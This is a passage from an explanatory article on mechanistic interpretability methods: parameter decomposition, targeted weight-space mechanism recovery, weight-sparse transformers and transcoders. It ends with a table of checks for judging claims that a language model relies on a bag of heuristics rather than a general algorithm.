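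Requiring unused parts to be harmless makes it hard to misdescribe an algorithm as a table. The layer described earlier adds five hours by rotating a circle of hours, and two rank-one parts can describe that rotation exactly. A table would have 24 parts, each reading the direction of one hour and writing the rotated direction. It gives the correct answer when only the right part is switched on, so it uses one part per input instead of two. But the 24 directions overlap, so the output is 12 times too large when all the parts are switched on. The table fails the requirement, and the method should prefer the two-part description. If the layer really contained 24 separate detectors, the unused ones would output nothing even when switched on, and the 24-part table would pass.

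In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used both random multipliers and an optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination within the permitted range. On average, 205 parts were important at each token.

A test for splitting varied the number of parts available to parameter decomposition from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that parameter decomposition does not divide the weights more finely just because more parts are available.

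A second comparison, of how often parts split in a larger decomposition, is less convincing. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of parts in parameter decomposition. But a part with no match would also count as not having split, and parts from different parameter decomposition runs often match poorly. The average similarity between closest matches from different random starts was about 0.5, the cutoff that Bushnaq and colleagues used to define a match. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent between runs, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

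The parts also miss some of what the model does. Keeping only those marked as important raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached 12% of the way through training. The guarantee against tables is also incomplete. The damaging combinations found by a short search changed the model's predictions moderately, but those found by a search 16 times as long changed them drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is necessary, since even a good description may fail in rare combinations that nobody would use.

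### When a method prefers fewer parts

A decomposition method that rewards using fewer parts can merge separate rules. If one rule reads direction v and writes u₁, and another reads v and writes u₂, their sum is (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ, a single rank-one part. The two rules may apply to different inputs, with later neurons filtering out the unwanted effect, but the reward for fewer parts does not favor keeping them separate.

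Bushnaq and colleagues describe a constructed network in which 64 circuits could merge into eight parts in this way. They also saw signs of merging in language models, where some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed along the part's direction or against it. To discourage merging, they added a penalty that multiplies a part's importance by a logarithm of how often it is used. If a part used 1,000 times splits into two parts used 500 times each, the logarithm falls from about 10 to about 9. The objective therefore pushes parts both to split and to merge, and the balance depends on how researchers weight the two pressures.

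Decomposing the weights also leaves out part of the computation. Neurons apply a non-linear function to the sum of the parts' outputs, which makes the parts interact, and Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet fully explained those interactions. A short list of weight parts therefore does not yet specify an algorithm.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. They targeted three inputs in a toy network with 100 mechanisms and recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms.

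They then studied how language models complete the common Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". In the four-layer model, they found 77 parts when they targeted both lines together. When they targeted each line separately, 32 of the 77 reappeared for both lines, 18 only for numpy and 19 only for pandas. The method's output can therefore include both shared machinery and narrow associations from the same model.

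In a larger, 12-layer model, they chose two pairs of parts and swapped the directions that the numpy and pandas parts write to. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is strong evidence for separate stored associations, because the decomposition was not trained to make the swap work.

However, the method is itself biased towards parts that are specific to the chosen inputs, because it penalizes the listed parts for being important on other text. It may also miss a mechanism if another one can do the same job. The 12-layer model is only about the size of GPT-2 Small, so these results do not show what the method would find in Llama 3 8B.

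### Training a network to have small circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. Training forces most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

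These circuits are easier to read because training limited the number of connections. They show what a network can learn with this constraint, but not what an ordinary network learns. Sparse training might produce a general algorithm where ordinary training would produce heuristics, because a shared procedure may need fewer connections than many separate rules. It might also do the reverse, because a rotation that involves thousands of neurons may be impractical with few connections, and the sparse network might learn local rules instead.

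Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to convert between their activations. Text predictions must still be good when a computation passes through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. Researchers can use the bridges to test a circuit from the sparse model on the dense one, but good predictions from the mixture do not prove that both models take the same steps.

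Even an interpretable network can produce a long list of separate explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in a dense Pythia model. Explaining every weight would still not show which weights belong to the same mechanism.

### How to judge a published claim

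Someone assessing a claim that a model uses a bag of heuristics can combine these checks. Each has outcomes that should raise or lower confidence in the claim:

| Check | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the dictionary's width | The rules level off in number and keep their ranges | The rules multiply and their ranges shrink |
| Allow more active features | The narrow rules remain | A few broad features replace them |
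| Change the tool | Methods with different biases find the same divisions | The divisions move or disappear |
| Group features by when they are active | The groups have no simple common structure | The features in a group cover one curve |
| Analyse planted networks | The tool separates planted bags from planted algorithms | It reports a bag for both |
| Randomize the model's weights | Far fewer rules match | About as many rules match |

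Tests on networks with planted algorithms should come first. If a tool reports a bag of heuristics for nearly every planted algorithm, running it again at another width adds little. The planted tasks should resemble the task the claim is about, and the tool should have the same settings and similar spare capacity in both cases.

Of the outcomes in the table, rules that multiply as the dictionary grows are a clear warning that the tool may be splitting one algorithm, but a stable number of rules is only modest support for separate heuristics. The ten character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku kept similar ranges across dictionaries, although they lie on a single curve. A stable set of rules may also reflect the model's neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased a transcoder's width, the share of neurons with a matching feature rose from 78% at 32,000 features to 93% at 256,000 and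 then levelled off.

Agreement between an SAE and a transcoder is weaker evidence than it seems, because both have a sparsity penalty. Comparing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can expose shortcuts that skip layers, but it has the same limitation. Agreement with parameter decomposition or with the model's own neurons is stronger evidence. If parameter decomposition produces one component where the other tools produce many, the researcher should check whether it has merged separate rules, for example by testing inputs on which the component is active in opposite directions.

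Testing the same tool under different conditions also helps, because a replacement that works only under its training conditions is a poor basis for counting a model's rules. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to match the model's final predictions while each received the original model's activations. When each transcoder's input instead included the errors of earlier ones, the increase in prediction error went from as little as 0.18 to about 3. For parameter decomposition, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42.

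If the claim is based on neurons, the researcher has no dictionary width to vary, but can change the threshold for matching a neuron to a rule, add rule types such as carries, and rotate the activations to see whether another set of directions gives a shorter description. If these checks suggest a shared quantity, the researcher still has to test it by intervening on the model.

If a tool reports a bag of heuristics equally often for planted algorithms and planted bags, its result on Llama 3 8B is uninformative, and confidence should rest on the other evidence. The failed check does not prove that the model uses a general algorithm.
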